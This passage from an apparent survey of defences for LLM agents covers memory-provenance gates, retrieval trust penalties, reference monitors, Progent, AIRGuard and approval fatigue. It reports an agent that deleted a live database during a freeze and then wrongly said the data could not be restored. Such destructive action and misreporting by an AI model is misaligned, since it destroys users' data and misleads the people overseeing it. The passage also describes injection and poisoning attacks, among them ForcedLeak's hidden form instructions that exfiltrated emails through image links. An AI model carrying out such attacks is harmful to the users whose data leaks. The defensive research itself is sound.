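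5. If the verifier accepts, the tool sends exactly that text. The agent may use it again with the email tool, but has to ask before using it with another one.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. One of them, Action Integrity, states that every value reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user, character for character, or approved by the user in that exact form for that specific tool.

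Reasoning Integrity concerns hidden influence on the planning model. Imagine two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, in which the user types the same things and all random choices are the same, but the untrusted memories differ in any way at all. Let $\mathrm{DT}$ be the full record of what the gate displayed and what the verifier decided, and let $\mathrm{Beh}_P$ be the planning model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

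$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \implies \mathrm{Beh}_P(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}_P(\rho_2).$$

Untrusted memory can change the agent's behaviour only if it also changes something at the gate. An attacker can still plant text that looks convincing when the gate displays it.

Both theorems assume that the software labels content by its real source, never alters stored entries and displays them faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever approves a value intends it for that tool. This assumption can fail if a user is careless or a language model is deceived. Reasoning Integrity holds even if the approvals are wrong. Neither theorem covers compromised surrounding software or information leaked through timing.

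Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, verified both theorems for the core single-user system, though the proof files are so far available only on request. Lean checked a mathematical model of PerMIT, which actual code may not match. For example, Trojan Hippo's software includes a defence that should block outgoing mail once the agent has read untrusted content, but Jiang and colleagues found that the email search tool updated one trust record while the sending tool consulted another. On GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two configurations, despite a policy that should have stopped them.

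PerMIT recorded no successful attacks on Trojan Hippo with any of seven agent models, whether the verifier was an idealised user who always decided correctly or one of three language-model set-ups. These results are weak evidence of how well the verifiers work. Even with a gate that accepted everything, attacks succeeded only 0–10% of the time on the four models tested, partly because the second model sometimes refused the attack or returned clean text. Nobody has yet searched for attacks tuned to deceive the live verifiers. The language-model verifiers also rejected 3–34% of harmless requests. In the worst case for Kimi-K2.5, this cut a combined score for useful memory functions from 90 to 50.

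An approval also covers only one value for one tool, which may be less than a user expects. It applies regardless of the task, the date or the other values in the call, so two values that someone approved separately can appear together in a message that nobody reviewed.

For shared memory, PerMIT lets users rely on each other's approvals. In the tests, once ten users had confirmed an entry for a tool, others could use it with that tool without asking for approval. If each honest reviewer catches a poisoned entry at least 60% of the time, the calculated chance that it gains this status is below 0.9% per attempt. The simulations of shared approval used programmed reviewers, and Lean did not check the proofs for this part of PerMIT.

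### False statements with no instruction

A user can still confirm a false value, and neither theorem rules this out. If the web page gave the wrong number for the dentist, the gate will display that number, and a user who asked because they had forgotten the right one will probably accept it. A user could confirm a changed bank account on a supplier's invoice in the same way.

Karunanidhi measured how much damage plain false statements can do, using LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can answer questions about a user from long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short, ordinary exchanges that gave a wrong answer. In one, the assistant says the user has 15 Spotify playlists, when the real number is 20. The 360 false entries made up 1.2% of the memory and were not tuned against the system, but they reduced the agent's accuracy from 85%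 to 30%.

Aegis screened all 360 entries and rejected none. Its full screen had caught 83% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless text containing typical injection words. The 1.5% false-positive rate in the paper's abstract is for the version without a language model. A better detector of the same kind is unlikely to help, because nothing in the wording of "you have 15 playlists" shows that it is false. Comparing the entry with other memories might reveal a conflict with an earlier count of 20, but the user may have deleted some playlists, so the conflict alone wouldn't show which number is current.

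Aegis has a second defence, which ranks entries from untrusted sources lower when the agent searches its memory. Leaving aside some smaller terms, the score of an entry is

$$w_s \cdot \text{similarity} + w_t \cdot \text{trust},$$

where similarity measures how closely the entry matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. An untrusted entry therefore ranks above a trusted one if its similarity is higher by more than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$. With the default weights, $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, this margin is 0.175. The false entries repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the penalty was too small to stop them. Raising $w_t$ to 0.35 and lowering $w_s$ to 0.45 increases the margin to 0.544, which is enough.

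Karunanidhi then tested the stronger penalty on two more memories. In one, most of the untrusted entries were harmless. The other had no poisoned entries, but the entries with the correct answers came from untrusted sources.

| Contents of the memory | Accuracy without penalty | Default penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entries are the only untrusted ones | 30% | 32% | 48% |
| False entries among many harmless untrusted ones | 32% | not tested | 70% |
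| No false entries, correct answers untrusted | 86% | not tested | 4% |

The 70% figure is inflated because none of the harmless untrusted entries contained an answer, so removing them also removed distractions. In the last row, the penalty kept the correct evidence out of the results for all 120 questions. Similarity can't exceed 1, so with a margin of 0.544, an untrusted entry can never outrank a trusted one whose similarity is above 0.456. A long chat history will nearly always contain enough trusted entries above that threshold to fill the results. The agent failed safely in 96% of these cases, declining to answer instead of inventing something.

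This last group would include the dentist's number and most of what an agent learns from the web. A strong penalty protects the user's own statements by making the agent forget nearly everything else.

Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of this penalty is usable. The tests covered only two settings, on one memory system with one embedding model, so the broader conclusion rests on the arithmetic and on how similar the entries in a memory are to each other. Karunanidhi works on Aegis, so the results are unfavourable to the author's own product. The proposed alternative, which nobody has tested yet, is to limit how many of the retrieved entries may come from untrusted sources, so that these entries neither crowd out the rest nor disappear completely.

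### Rolling back and deleting

Some poisoned entries will get through, so the operator needs a way to remove them later. The simplest way is to restore a snapshot from before the attack, but this requires knowing when the attack happened, and the agent loses everything useful it has learned since. Lin and colleagues add that restoring a snapshot must not undo decisions made after it was taken. For example, if the user deleted their medical details in March, restoring a snapshot from February should not bring them back.

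Deleting only the poisoned entry preserves more of the agent's memory, but the agent may already have built on that entry. In one study that the survey cites, agents developed new skills from a set of old ones that included harmful skills. Removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

Removing everything derived from an entry can erase much of an agent's memory, depending on how much of the conversation each summary covers. LinEra, a system that records which sources each summary drew on, deletes all the summaries that depend on a deleted source. In its tests, the user asked the agent to forget 1% of the conversation. When the agent had summarised whole sessions, this erased 73% of the derived memories and roughly halved its score on later questions, from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised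 four turns at a time, this erased 3.8% of them, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. Operators have to choose how much each summary covers before an attack, when shorter summaries may seem to waste space.

Restoring the memory also does not undo actions the agent has already taken. If the agent has sent the user's message to a stranger's number, correcting the number will not recall the message. ChronoMem, a system for restoring snapshots, explicitly excludes such external effects from its scope.

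## Controlling actions when they are executed

The last chance to stop an agent from texting a stranger instead of the dentist comes after the model proposes the message and before the tool sends it. By then the runtime has the model's choice of tool and arguments. A control at this point only has to check whether this message may go to this number, not whether a web page or an old memory misled the model.

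### The reference monitor

Operating systems have a similar problem because they run untrusted programs. To open a file, a program must make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the protected core of the system. The kernel checks whether the program has permission. Pirch and colleagues apply this arrangement to agents. The language model corresponds to the untrusted user, tools to system calls, and the runtime to the kernel.

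Security engineers call this kind of checkpoint a reference monitor. *Causality Laundering* (2026) lists three properties that it needs and explains how ARM, a monitor for agents, achieves them. The first is complete mediation, which means that every action passes through the check. ARM achieves this by being the only connection between the model and the tool server. The monitor must also be tamper-proof, so ARM runs in a separate process where the agent cannot edit its rules. Finally, people must be able to verify that the monitor works. ARM uses four layers of fixed rules that people can test one at a time, and it blocks a call if any layer rejects it.

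Many agents don't isolate their access controls from the code that processes incoming text. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the text-processing code, so an attacker who gains control of the text-processing code may be able to bypass the file controls. The agent also shouldn't be able to approve its own requests, because an attacker could inject an instruction to do so. In *Agenra* (2026), which introduces a language for authorisation rules, the agent can propose calls but can't change the policy or issue approvals.

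A monitor for tool calls inspects the tool's name and arguments, but one call can trigger many actions. A script, for example, may open files and contact servers without making another tool call. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore checks the system calls that a tool makes while it runs. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where all data enters or leaves the agent's isolated environment, so it covers every interface the agent uses. Monitors at this level detect more actions but have less information about their purpose. *Kairos* points out that whether an action is authorised often depends on where its data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on what the user wanted, which it cannot specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block actions will therefore refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

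### Judging an action and limiting its reach

Some execution-time controls use fixed rules, a language model or a person to judge each action before it runs. An opinion piece from the technical publisher O'Reilly argues for fixed rules where possible, because an attacker who misleads the agent's language model may be able to mislead a second one in the same way. It accepts that no fixed rule can answer some questions, such as whether an email is phishing.

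AgentBouncer combines rules with an LLM judge. A preset profile covers the expected system calls, and the judge decides whether any others are safe and necessary for the task. AgentBouncer reuses each decision for the rest of the run. The judge can also extend permission for one file to everything in a folder above it, which saves time but would also apply a wrong decision to the whole folder.

Other controls limit what the agent can do, even when an action has been misjudged. They apply the principle of least privilege, giving the agent only the access its task requires.

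- A sandbox is a closed-off environment where code can reach only the files and services that the operator has put there.
- Narrow credentials allow only certain operations, so a key for reading a calendar cannot delete email. O'Reilly suggests granting access for one action at a time, because a general agent may summarise a file and query company data in the same session.
- Network limits restrict which servers the agent can contact.
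- Spending caps and call quotas limit the total, however many separate actions the agent takes. Agenra charges a call to the quota as soon as it admits the call, even if the tool then fails and nobody knows what happened.
- Reversible operations leave time to discard a mistake. Kairos can put changes to files in a staging area and hold back messages to other people. If it later refuses a message, it has to tell the agent, which would otherwise carry on as if the message had gone.

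These limits reduce the damage from a wrong verdict, but they don't distinguish between good and bad uses of the access that remains, so a thief can still take 500 euros a day under a daily cap of 500 euros.

### One call through a gate

An action gate is a reference monitor for tool calls. Suppose the agent that handles a company's mail can also pay small invoices. Its policy might look like this, with amounts in euros:

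```
when the agent calls pay(account, amount):
    if account is not in approved_accounts:   block
    if amount > 1000:                         block
    if paid_today + amount > 2000:            block
    if amount > 200:                          escalate
    otherwise:                                allow

when the agent calls send_email(to, body):
    if to is in contacts:                     allow
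    otherwise:                                escalate

when the agent calls read_email(message):     allow

any other call:                               block
```

The gate applies the first rule that matches. When the courier's notice arrives with its 40-euro fee, the payment goes through.

1. The model proposes a call to `pay` with the courier's account number and the amount 40.
2. The gate parses the call and checks that the tool exists, that the account number is in the right format and that the amount is a positive number.
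3. The gate looks up the rules for `pay`. The account is on the approved list, and the amount is below every limit.
4. The verdict is to allow the call, so the runtime runs the payment tool with exactly these arguments.
5. The gate logs the call, the verdict and the result, and adds 40 to the day's total.

If an injection changed the account number, the first rule would block the payment, and the gate would return an error message so the agent could carry on with its other work. An invoice for 600 euros would go to a person for approval. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), the monitor ties each approval to a hash of the complete call, so the agent needs a new approval if it changes any argument.

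The gate can apply these rules only because the call has a fixed structure. If the model had written "please pay the courier", O'Reilly notes that another language model would have had to interpret the sentence. The gate must also compare the call with values from a source the attacker cannot write to. If an email asks the agent to pay "the outstanding balance", the model can extract a figure from the email, but the gate should check it against the company's own accounts. The policy above has no such check, so it would allow a fee of 40 euros even if the courier's listed price were 14.

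### Rules written for each task

A fixed policy has to cover everything the agent might do, which is usually far more than it needs for one task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy for each task instead. The rules allow or forbid tool calls depending on their arguments. Ordinary code enforces them, checking forbid rules first and blocking any call that no rule allows.

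In their main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The policy changes as the agent learns what the task involves.

1. At first, the agent may only search for that email.
2. The email asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack. The policy-writing model proposes allowing the agent to read recent emails, look up the user's Slack name and post a message.
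3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the new policy allows messages only to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so the gate blocks the call. The agent goes on to post the summary.

The model that updates the policy also reads the emails, so the injection might persuade it to add a rule for sending email. Progent guards against this with a deterministic check. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that a policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

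$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy did not. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks this for every possible argument. Any other change needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore shrink but never grow.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both, the agent completed about as many user tasks as it did without Progent. In these tests, however, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. This meant the solver could not have stopped anything, so the figures measure how well the language model wrote policies, not how much the guarantee added. On AgentDojo, the initial policy without updates had already reduced attack success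 to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions. Shi and colleagues' standing rule allowing non-sensitive, read-only tools probably kept this share low by reducing the number of new permissions the agent needed.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results could lead an update to loosen them. The solver addresses the second objection if somebody reviews the expansions, but it cannot check whether the initial policy was correct. In most of the successful attacks on ASB, the attacker's tool had a very similar name and description to a harmless one, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without already knowing which tools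 to trust.

### Authority and risk in AIRGuard

*AIRGuard* addresses what Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call authority confusion, in which an agent mistakes something it has read for permission to act. For example, a document may describe a web address as an "audit" endpoint, but that does not authorise the agent to send the company's reports there. AIRGuard handles each proposed action in five steps.

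1. It translates the tool call into a common form with the kind of action, its target, its expected effect and the content that prompted it. Equivalent tools in different agent frameworks then fall under the same rules.
2. It checks whether the agent has authority for this action on this target. Authority has to come from the user, a trusted policy or explicit consent, and it can expire.
3. It estimates the risk of sensitive actions as low, ambiguous or high.
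4. It chooses one of seven responses, which include allowing the action, asking the user, running it in a sandbox and blocking it. A low risk estimate cannot make up for missing authority.
5. It records the action and looks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a password and then contacting an outside server.

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 50 harmless tasks and 91 attacks, most of which come through third-party skills and their helper files. DTAP-150 has 50 harmless tasks and 100 attacks, in areas such as finance, law and telecoms. Each cell in the table gives the result without AIRGuard and then with it.

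| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% → 3.3% | 88% → 84% |
| AgentTrap | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| AgentTrap | GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% → 8.8% | 94% → 90% |
| AgentTrap | GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% |
| DTAP-150 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
| DTAP-150 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
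| DTAP-150 | GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |
| DTAP-150 | GPT-5.3-codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% |

Attack success fell in every row, though for GPT-5.4-mini on AgentTrap it fell only from 12 attacks to 8, which could be chance. AIRGuard had little effect on harmless tasks in AgentTrap, a benchmark that four of AIRGuard's five authors also helped to write. On DTAP-150 it lowered the success rate on harmless tasks by 11 to 18 percentage points. The abstract omits this drop. It compares AIRGuard's 76% for Claude Haiku 4.5 with 52% and 42% for two competing defences, ARGUS and MELON, but not with the 94% that the agent achieved with no defence. The 75% for GPT-5.4-mini must be an error or be based on a different number of tasks, because a score out of 50 tasks can only be an even percentage.

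Qin and colleagues also put AIRGuard's policy into the prompt and left GPT-5.4-mini to apply it. On DTAP-150, this reduced attack success from 22% to 17%, while having the guard enforce the policy reduced it to 4%. The prompt didn't reduce the number of harmless tasks completed.

With the two GPT models, 17 AgentTrap attacks got past AIRGuard. In 11 of these, AIRGuard did not identify the decisive action as risky, typically because it looked like part of the task. The authority check needs less judgement, but it can stop attacks for unrelated reasons. In one AgentTrap case, a helper script would have added a hidden note to a presentation. AIRGuard blocked the script because the agent had no authority to run programs, so the user got no presentation either. In another, an attacker wanted the agent to produce a misleading ranking of suppliers. AIRGuard refused access to one file and allowed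 seven others, and the agent never wrote the ranking. Such broad restrictions would also explain some of the agent's failures on harmless tasks.

### Actions outside the gate's view

A rule can cover one way of doing something and miss another. The invoice agent's policy requires approval for emails to strangers, but an agent that can run code could send the same email from a script. The last line of the policy blocks this only until somebody adds a tool for running code. A rule for that tool can control whether the agent may run code, but O'Reilly notes that a sandbox is still needed to contain what the code does.

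The same gap can appear when an operator installs a guard. AIRGuard cannot stop actions inside a tool server or in code that runs outside its control. Progent's proxy mode requires no changes to the agent, but does not cover tools built into the agent. Shi and colleagues recommend adding Progent to the agent's own code if those tools need protection.

Even a reply to the user can have effects outside the conversation, as a vulnerability in Salesforce's Agentforce showed. Companies that use Salesforce can put an enquiry form for potential customers on their websites. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a forum repost of Noma Labs' report, describes how the lab's researchers hid instructions in the form's description field, which accepts 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, it looked up the email addresses of other potential customers and included them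 in the web address of an image in its reply. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the email addresses to the researchers' server.

### An allowlist with an expired domain

Salesforce already had a control that should have prevented this, a list of the only domains from which browsers could load images on its pages. One listed domain, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired, and the researchers bought it for five dollars. The browser therefore applied the rule correctly when it loaded images from a domain Salesforce no longer owned. The list was broad even without the expired domain, because it included every address under amazonaws.com, where Amazon hosts material for many customers.

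Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. Salesforce recovered the domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), began checking the links its agents produce against a list of trusted addresses. Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, adds that Salesforce audited and corrected the list for images. The new check is closer to the agent, but it too depends on someone keeping a list up to date.

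O'Reilly uses this case to argue for deterministic checks on actions, including lists of permitted destinations, but such a list was the control that failed here. The case supports checking actions, and it also shows that a deterministic check depends on the quality of its policy. *Agenra* points out that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. A monitor will also keep applying a permission that somebody should have removed.

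### Asking a person

Human approval is meant for cases that a rule cannot settle. In August 2025, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* (2025) announced that at least ten more Agentforce actions would require confirmation because of the risk of prompt injection. These actions ranged from resetting a password to adding a comment to a support case. Salesforce warned that its agents would ask for confirmation more often.

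People who see many harmless requests may start to approve requests without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, its user will see a harmful one about every 200 days, after confirming thousands of harmless ones. Requiring the same click to post a comment as to reset a password probably makes approval fatigue worse.

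In Progent's test with human review, no attacks succeeded, which shows what attentive reviewers can catch in a benchmark full of attacks. The test doesn't measure how carefully someone reads the requests after several uneventful months. Progent reduces the number of requests by applying reductions in permissions automatically, and AIRGuard does so by allowing low-risk actions that are within the agent's authority. Both rely on an automated decision about which requests the person sees.

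### Permitted actions with harmful arguments

An action can pass every permission check and still be wrong. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested an agent in a business application on 25 scenarios designed to provoke mistakes, such as confusing two records with similar names. With some safety layers switched off, the application's own checks still caught most violations. However, the agent twice changed the wrong record without triggering a check, because the user had permission to make the change and the request was correctly formatted.

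Sohail and Haider's system deals with this by asking the user to choose when several records match and to confirm sensitive changes. With all its safety layers on, the agent took no unsafe actions and completed 23 of the 25 tasks, compared with 17 when some were off. Sohail and Haider attribute the extra completed tasks to specific error messages, which helped the model correct its requests, whereas the less restricted agent repeated failed attempts or claimed to have succeeded. The test was small, was run by the system's developers, and covered mistakes rather than attacks. Still, it suggests that checks can avoid the loss of usefulness seen with AIRGuard on DTAP-150 if they help the model find an acceptable action.

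Attackers can exploit permitted actions too. If a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, a seller may persuade it to choose their kettle over a better one. Progent explicitly excludes this kind of attack, since buying either kettle is within the task. Looking up an action's arguments in a trusted source helps only while the source is correct. *Agenra* gives the example of a compromised address book, which can supply the wrong address even when the monitor applies its rules correctly.

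*The Claws in Plain Sight* addresses valid tool calls that contain data they should not, such as one customer's details in a message to another company. Its monitor fixes the destination when the operator registers the tool, so the model cannot redirect the call. It then checks whether each value in the arguments comes from a source whose data may go to that destination for the current task. It can also recognise altered versions of protected data if the operator registered the transformation in advance. A model's paraphrase would be harder to detect, because its wording need not match anything the operator has registered.

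## What each kind of control catches, misses and sees in time

A filter that scans an email on Monday cannot take into account the payment the agent will make on Friday, and the gate that checks that payment may no longer have access to the email. Controls are also designed for different adversaries, and some failures do more harm than others.

| Control | Assumed adversary | Evidence available | When it acts | Damage if it fails |
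|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | Someone whose text looks like an attack | The text and usually its sender | Before the model reads the text | None yet |
| Memory check | Someone whose text reaches the store, or who can edit the store | The entry, other entries and any recorded source | When the agent writes or retrieves an entry | None outside the agent yet, but the entry can affect many sessions |
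| Action gate | Someone who may already control what the model proposes | The tool, its arguments and the policy | Before the tool runs | The action happens |
| Sandbox or spending cap | Someone whose action got past the gate | The resources the action uses | While the tool runs | Anything within the limit |
| Audit log | Anyone who cannot edit the log | Whatever the runtime recorded | Afterwards | The harm has happened and may continue |

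The action gate makes the most pessimistic assumption, that any proposal may be hostile, so it is useful even when there is no attacker. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) separates threats that come from an agent's own flaws, such as poor reasoning, from those that outside attackers start. A filter for injected instructions does not address the agent's own flaws.

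A missed email does no harm until the agent acts on it, so later controls can still help. If the gate wrongly allows a payment, the company has to rely on its spending cap and on the bank's willingness to return the money.

### From arrival to audit

A piece of text can pass through six stages, and the runtime knows different things at each.

1. **Arrival.** The runtime knows where the text came from, but not what the agent will use it for.
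2. **Storage.** The agent condenses the text into a memory entry. The runtime still knows the source and can record it.
3. **Retrieval.** The runtime knows what the user now wants and can compare the entry with others. It knows the source only if it recorded it earlier.
4. **Decision.** The model proposes an action. Its context may contain dozens of texts, and no control can reliably tell which of them prompted the proposal.
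5. **Action.** The gate has the exact tool and arguments, so it knows whether 20 euros or 20,000 are at stake.
6. **Audit.** People know what happened, perhaps because a supplier has complained.

The runtime has the most information about a text's origin at the start and about the stakes at the end. Karunanidhi makes a similar point about memory. A check at writing assesses whether the content is dangerous, while a check at retrieval assesses how far to trust it compared with everything else that matches the request. It is sometimes possible to judge this relative trust even when it is not possible to tell whether the content is dangerous. *The Price of Safety* (2026) adds a third group of memory defences, which check an entry just before it affects a decision. For agents in general, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends a control at every stage, with logging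 throughout.

The time between these stages varies. Chu sorts attacks by whether they finish within one call to the model, last for a session, or write to memory and take effect in a later session. The slowest involve gradual drift or tampering with the model's training. If an attack finishes within a session, the hostile page may still be in the context when the model proposes an action, so a judge could examine the page and the action together. If the attack takes effect through memory in a later session, the page is gone and only the memory entry remains.

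### Content that becomes harmful later

A check on arrival or at storage may pass content that is harmless at the time but that the agent later uses for something riskier. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a document stating that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights. Storing the statement is harmless, but if the agent later relies on it to open a database to Alice, it gives her access she never had. The paper concludes that designers have to judge security over time rather than one action at a time.

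In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how much a check at storage misses, using 1,227 cases of memory poisoning on ten models. Some cases used a single harmful entry, some split a false claim across several entries that each looked harmless, and some used an entry that mattered only for a particular later task, such as a month-end report. Without a defence, agents gave the planted response in 45% of the single-entry cases, 52% of the split cases and 77% of the delayed ones. A consistency check on each new entry reduced these rates to 5%, 23% and 28%.

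The check removed about nine tenths of the single-entry successes but little more than half of those with split claims, as expected, since it examined entries one at a time. When Gao and colleagues combined it with an anomaly filter and a ranking by reliability at retrieval, the success rates fell to 4%, 12% and 14%. Some of the delayed attacks were detectable at storage. One of the paper's examples is a standing instruction to copy a report to an outside address, which a good filter could flag before the report arrives.

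Content can also become unsafe without an attacker. *MemSecBench* (2026) lists memories that were correct when the agent stored them but have since expired, apply only under certain conditions, or belong to another customer or task. If a manager approves a discount for one customer in March, checking the entry again that month would not stop the agent from giving the discount to a different customer in June.

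### Sources that nobody recorded

An action gate cannot apply a rule about where an account number came from if the agent left out the source when it wrote its notes. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a web page that recommends a workflow for setting up monitors. The agent summarises this in memory as the user's own workflow. A gate that later checks for the user's approval finds apparent evidence of it. In one set of tests, based on AgentDojo, such summaries turned outside content into apparent user history or approval in 96–100% of cases.

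Xu and colleagues also tested a gate without reliable records of where memories came from. It stopped the attacks, but only by refusing actions the user had confirmed. When the platform kept those records separately from the text, the gate could block the unauthorised actions and allow the confirmed ones. This result assumes that the records are correct and that an attacker cannot edit them.

The paper behind Louck's origin-bound memory, *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), proves that, in its formal model, a system that does not attach the origin when it writes an entry can always reach a state that violates the security requirement. This is because two sources can lead to exactly the same entry, and nobody can then tell from the entry which one it came from. Real systems may differ from the model.

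An auditor has the same problem when a log contains only the call and the verdict, because the log shows that a payment happened but not which other payments relied on the same false email. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the tool, its arguments, its result and the later steps that used the result, all linked to their sources.

### A false change of bank details

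In a hypothetical case, a company's agent reads the company's mail, keeps notes on suppliers and pays small invoices. With the same limits as in the earlier example, any payment above 200 euros needs a person's approval. Nobody maintains a list of approved accounts, and the gate instead requires the account number to match the agent's own note on the supplier.

On 2 March, a criminal who has taken over the mailbox of Halden Paper, a supplier, sends an email from it saying that the firm has changed banks and giving a new account number. The email contains no other request. The agent updates its note. On 23 March, a genuine invoice for 180 euros arrives without bank details, and the agent pays it into the criminal's account.

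| Date | Control | Information available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | List of approved senders | The supplier's real address | Pass |
| 2 March | Signature on the email | A valid signature from the supplier's mail system | Pass |
| 2 March | Injection filter | A polite notice with no instruction to the agent | Pass |
| 2 March | Screen on new memories | A supplier's name and an account number | Pass |
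| 2 March | Comparison with older memories | An earlier note with a different number | Possible warning |
| 23 March | Hash of the stored note | A note unchanged since 2 March | Pass |
| 23 March | Action gate | A matching account and an amount of 180 euros | Allow |
| 23 March | Human approval | Nothing, because the amount is below 200 euros | Not triggered |
| April | Audit | The payment, and the email if the runtime recorded it | Discovery after the loss |

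Every control except the comparison applied its rule correctly and gave no warning. The comparison would show only that the bank account number had changed, which also happens when a firm changes banks.

If the criminal had used a similar-looking address, the list of approved senders would have stopped the email. A manually maintained list of approved accounts would have blocked the payment, unless the person updating it had relied on the same email. A rule could also require a phone call, to a number the company had before 2 March, before the first payment to any new account. The gate can apply that rule on 23 March only if information carried forward from the email shows that the account number is new and that nobody has confirmed it.

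*ClawSafety* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent received changed values by email and compared them with five other sources. All five contradicted the email, so the agent flagged likely fraud. In a later version of the attack, all five agreed with the email, and the agent accepted the false value. Halden Paper's customer has only one older note for comparison.

The closest measured match is in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026), which studied gates whose policy a language model writes from the user's request, as in Progent. When Claude Code and Codex automatically replaced the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary, the summary appeared as a message from the user in all 1,108 recorded cases. In one test, the user stated the right account, an attacker's notice gave another as plain data, and the user then asked the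 agent to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies written from the user's own words never allowed it.

In the invoice case, nobody at the company has told the agent which account is right, so the user's own words would not help. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for this situation. It applies to any system that has only the text to go on and no separate information about who wrote it. Let $p_L$ be the chance that such a system allows a payment to the account in a record when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $p_A$ the chance when an attacker wrote it. If $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases, then

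$$p_L - p_A \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A).$$

TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. It is 0 if they are identical in distribution and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance between genuine and forged bank notices is 0.1, a system that allows payment after 95% of genuine notices will also allow it after at least 85% of forged ones. If the forgeries are perfect, the two rates are equal. This limit applies to every language model, though a better one can get closer to it.

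Authenticating the source gives the system information beyond the text. In the invoice case, even that fails because the criminal controls the real mailbox. The phone call helps because it uses a different channel.

### An injected order for a forbidden action

Suppose the invoice agent reads an email with an instruction to delete the customer database. An injection filter may miss the instruction, but the gate still blocks the deletion because no rule allows it.

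*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a similar gate, which required a valid token for high-risk calls. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the forbidden call in 99.4–100% of trials when their context contained a forged record. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted it. The gate rejected every call without a token because it was designed to, so this result doesn't measure how often the models resist. The three models that attempted forbidden calls still completed 97.5–98.2% of the authorised deletions, so the gate wasn't blocking everything.

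### A mistake with no attacker

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent deleted the application's live database during a freeze, after he had told it not to make changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told him it could not restore the data, but a rollback worked.

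Nobody has reported an injection in this case, so an injection filter would have found nothing. A check on the source of the instructions would have passed them because Lemkin had given them himself. The freeze was only text in the agent's context, so it worked only if the model followed it. A gate or a database permission that blocked changes to live data would have worked whatever caused the mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The rollback limited the damage, though Lemkin might not have tried it if he had believed the agent.

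Mistakes are harder to stop when the action is normally allowed. In an example from *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026), a user asks the agent to send a summary to their manager, but the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory, which is a trusted source. A gate that checked only where values came from allowed all 50 errors of this kind. The paper's system, which also compares each value with what the user authorised, blocked all 50 errors and allowed all 50 harmless tasks.

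In those tests, the benchmark supplied a correct statement of what the user had authorised, so the results don't show how well the system would extract that information from a request. A stricter check, which required the exact value to appear in the request, also blocked all 50 errors but refused 16 harmless tasks, because people often write "my manager" instead of an email address.

### A memory store altered from outside

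If the criminal sends no email but instead breaks into the server and changes Halden Paper's account number in the agent's notes, the filter on incoming mail has nothing to examine. As in the invoice case, the gate receives a matching account and a small amount, so it allows the payment. This time the hash catches the attack, unless the criminal can also replace the stored hash.

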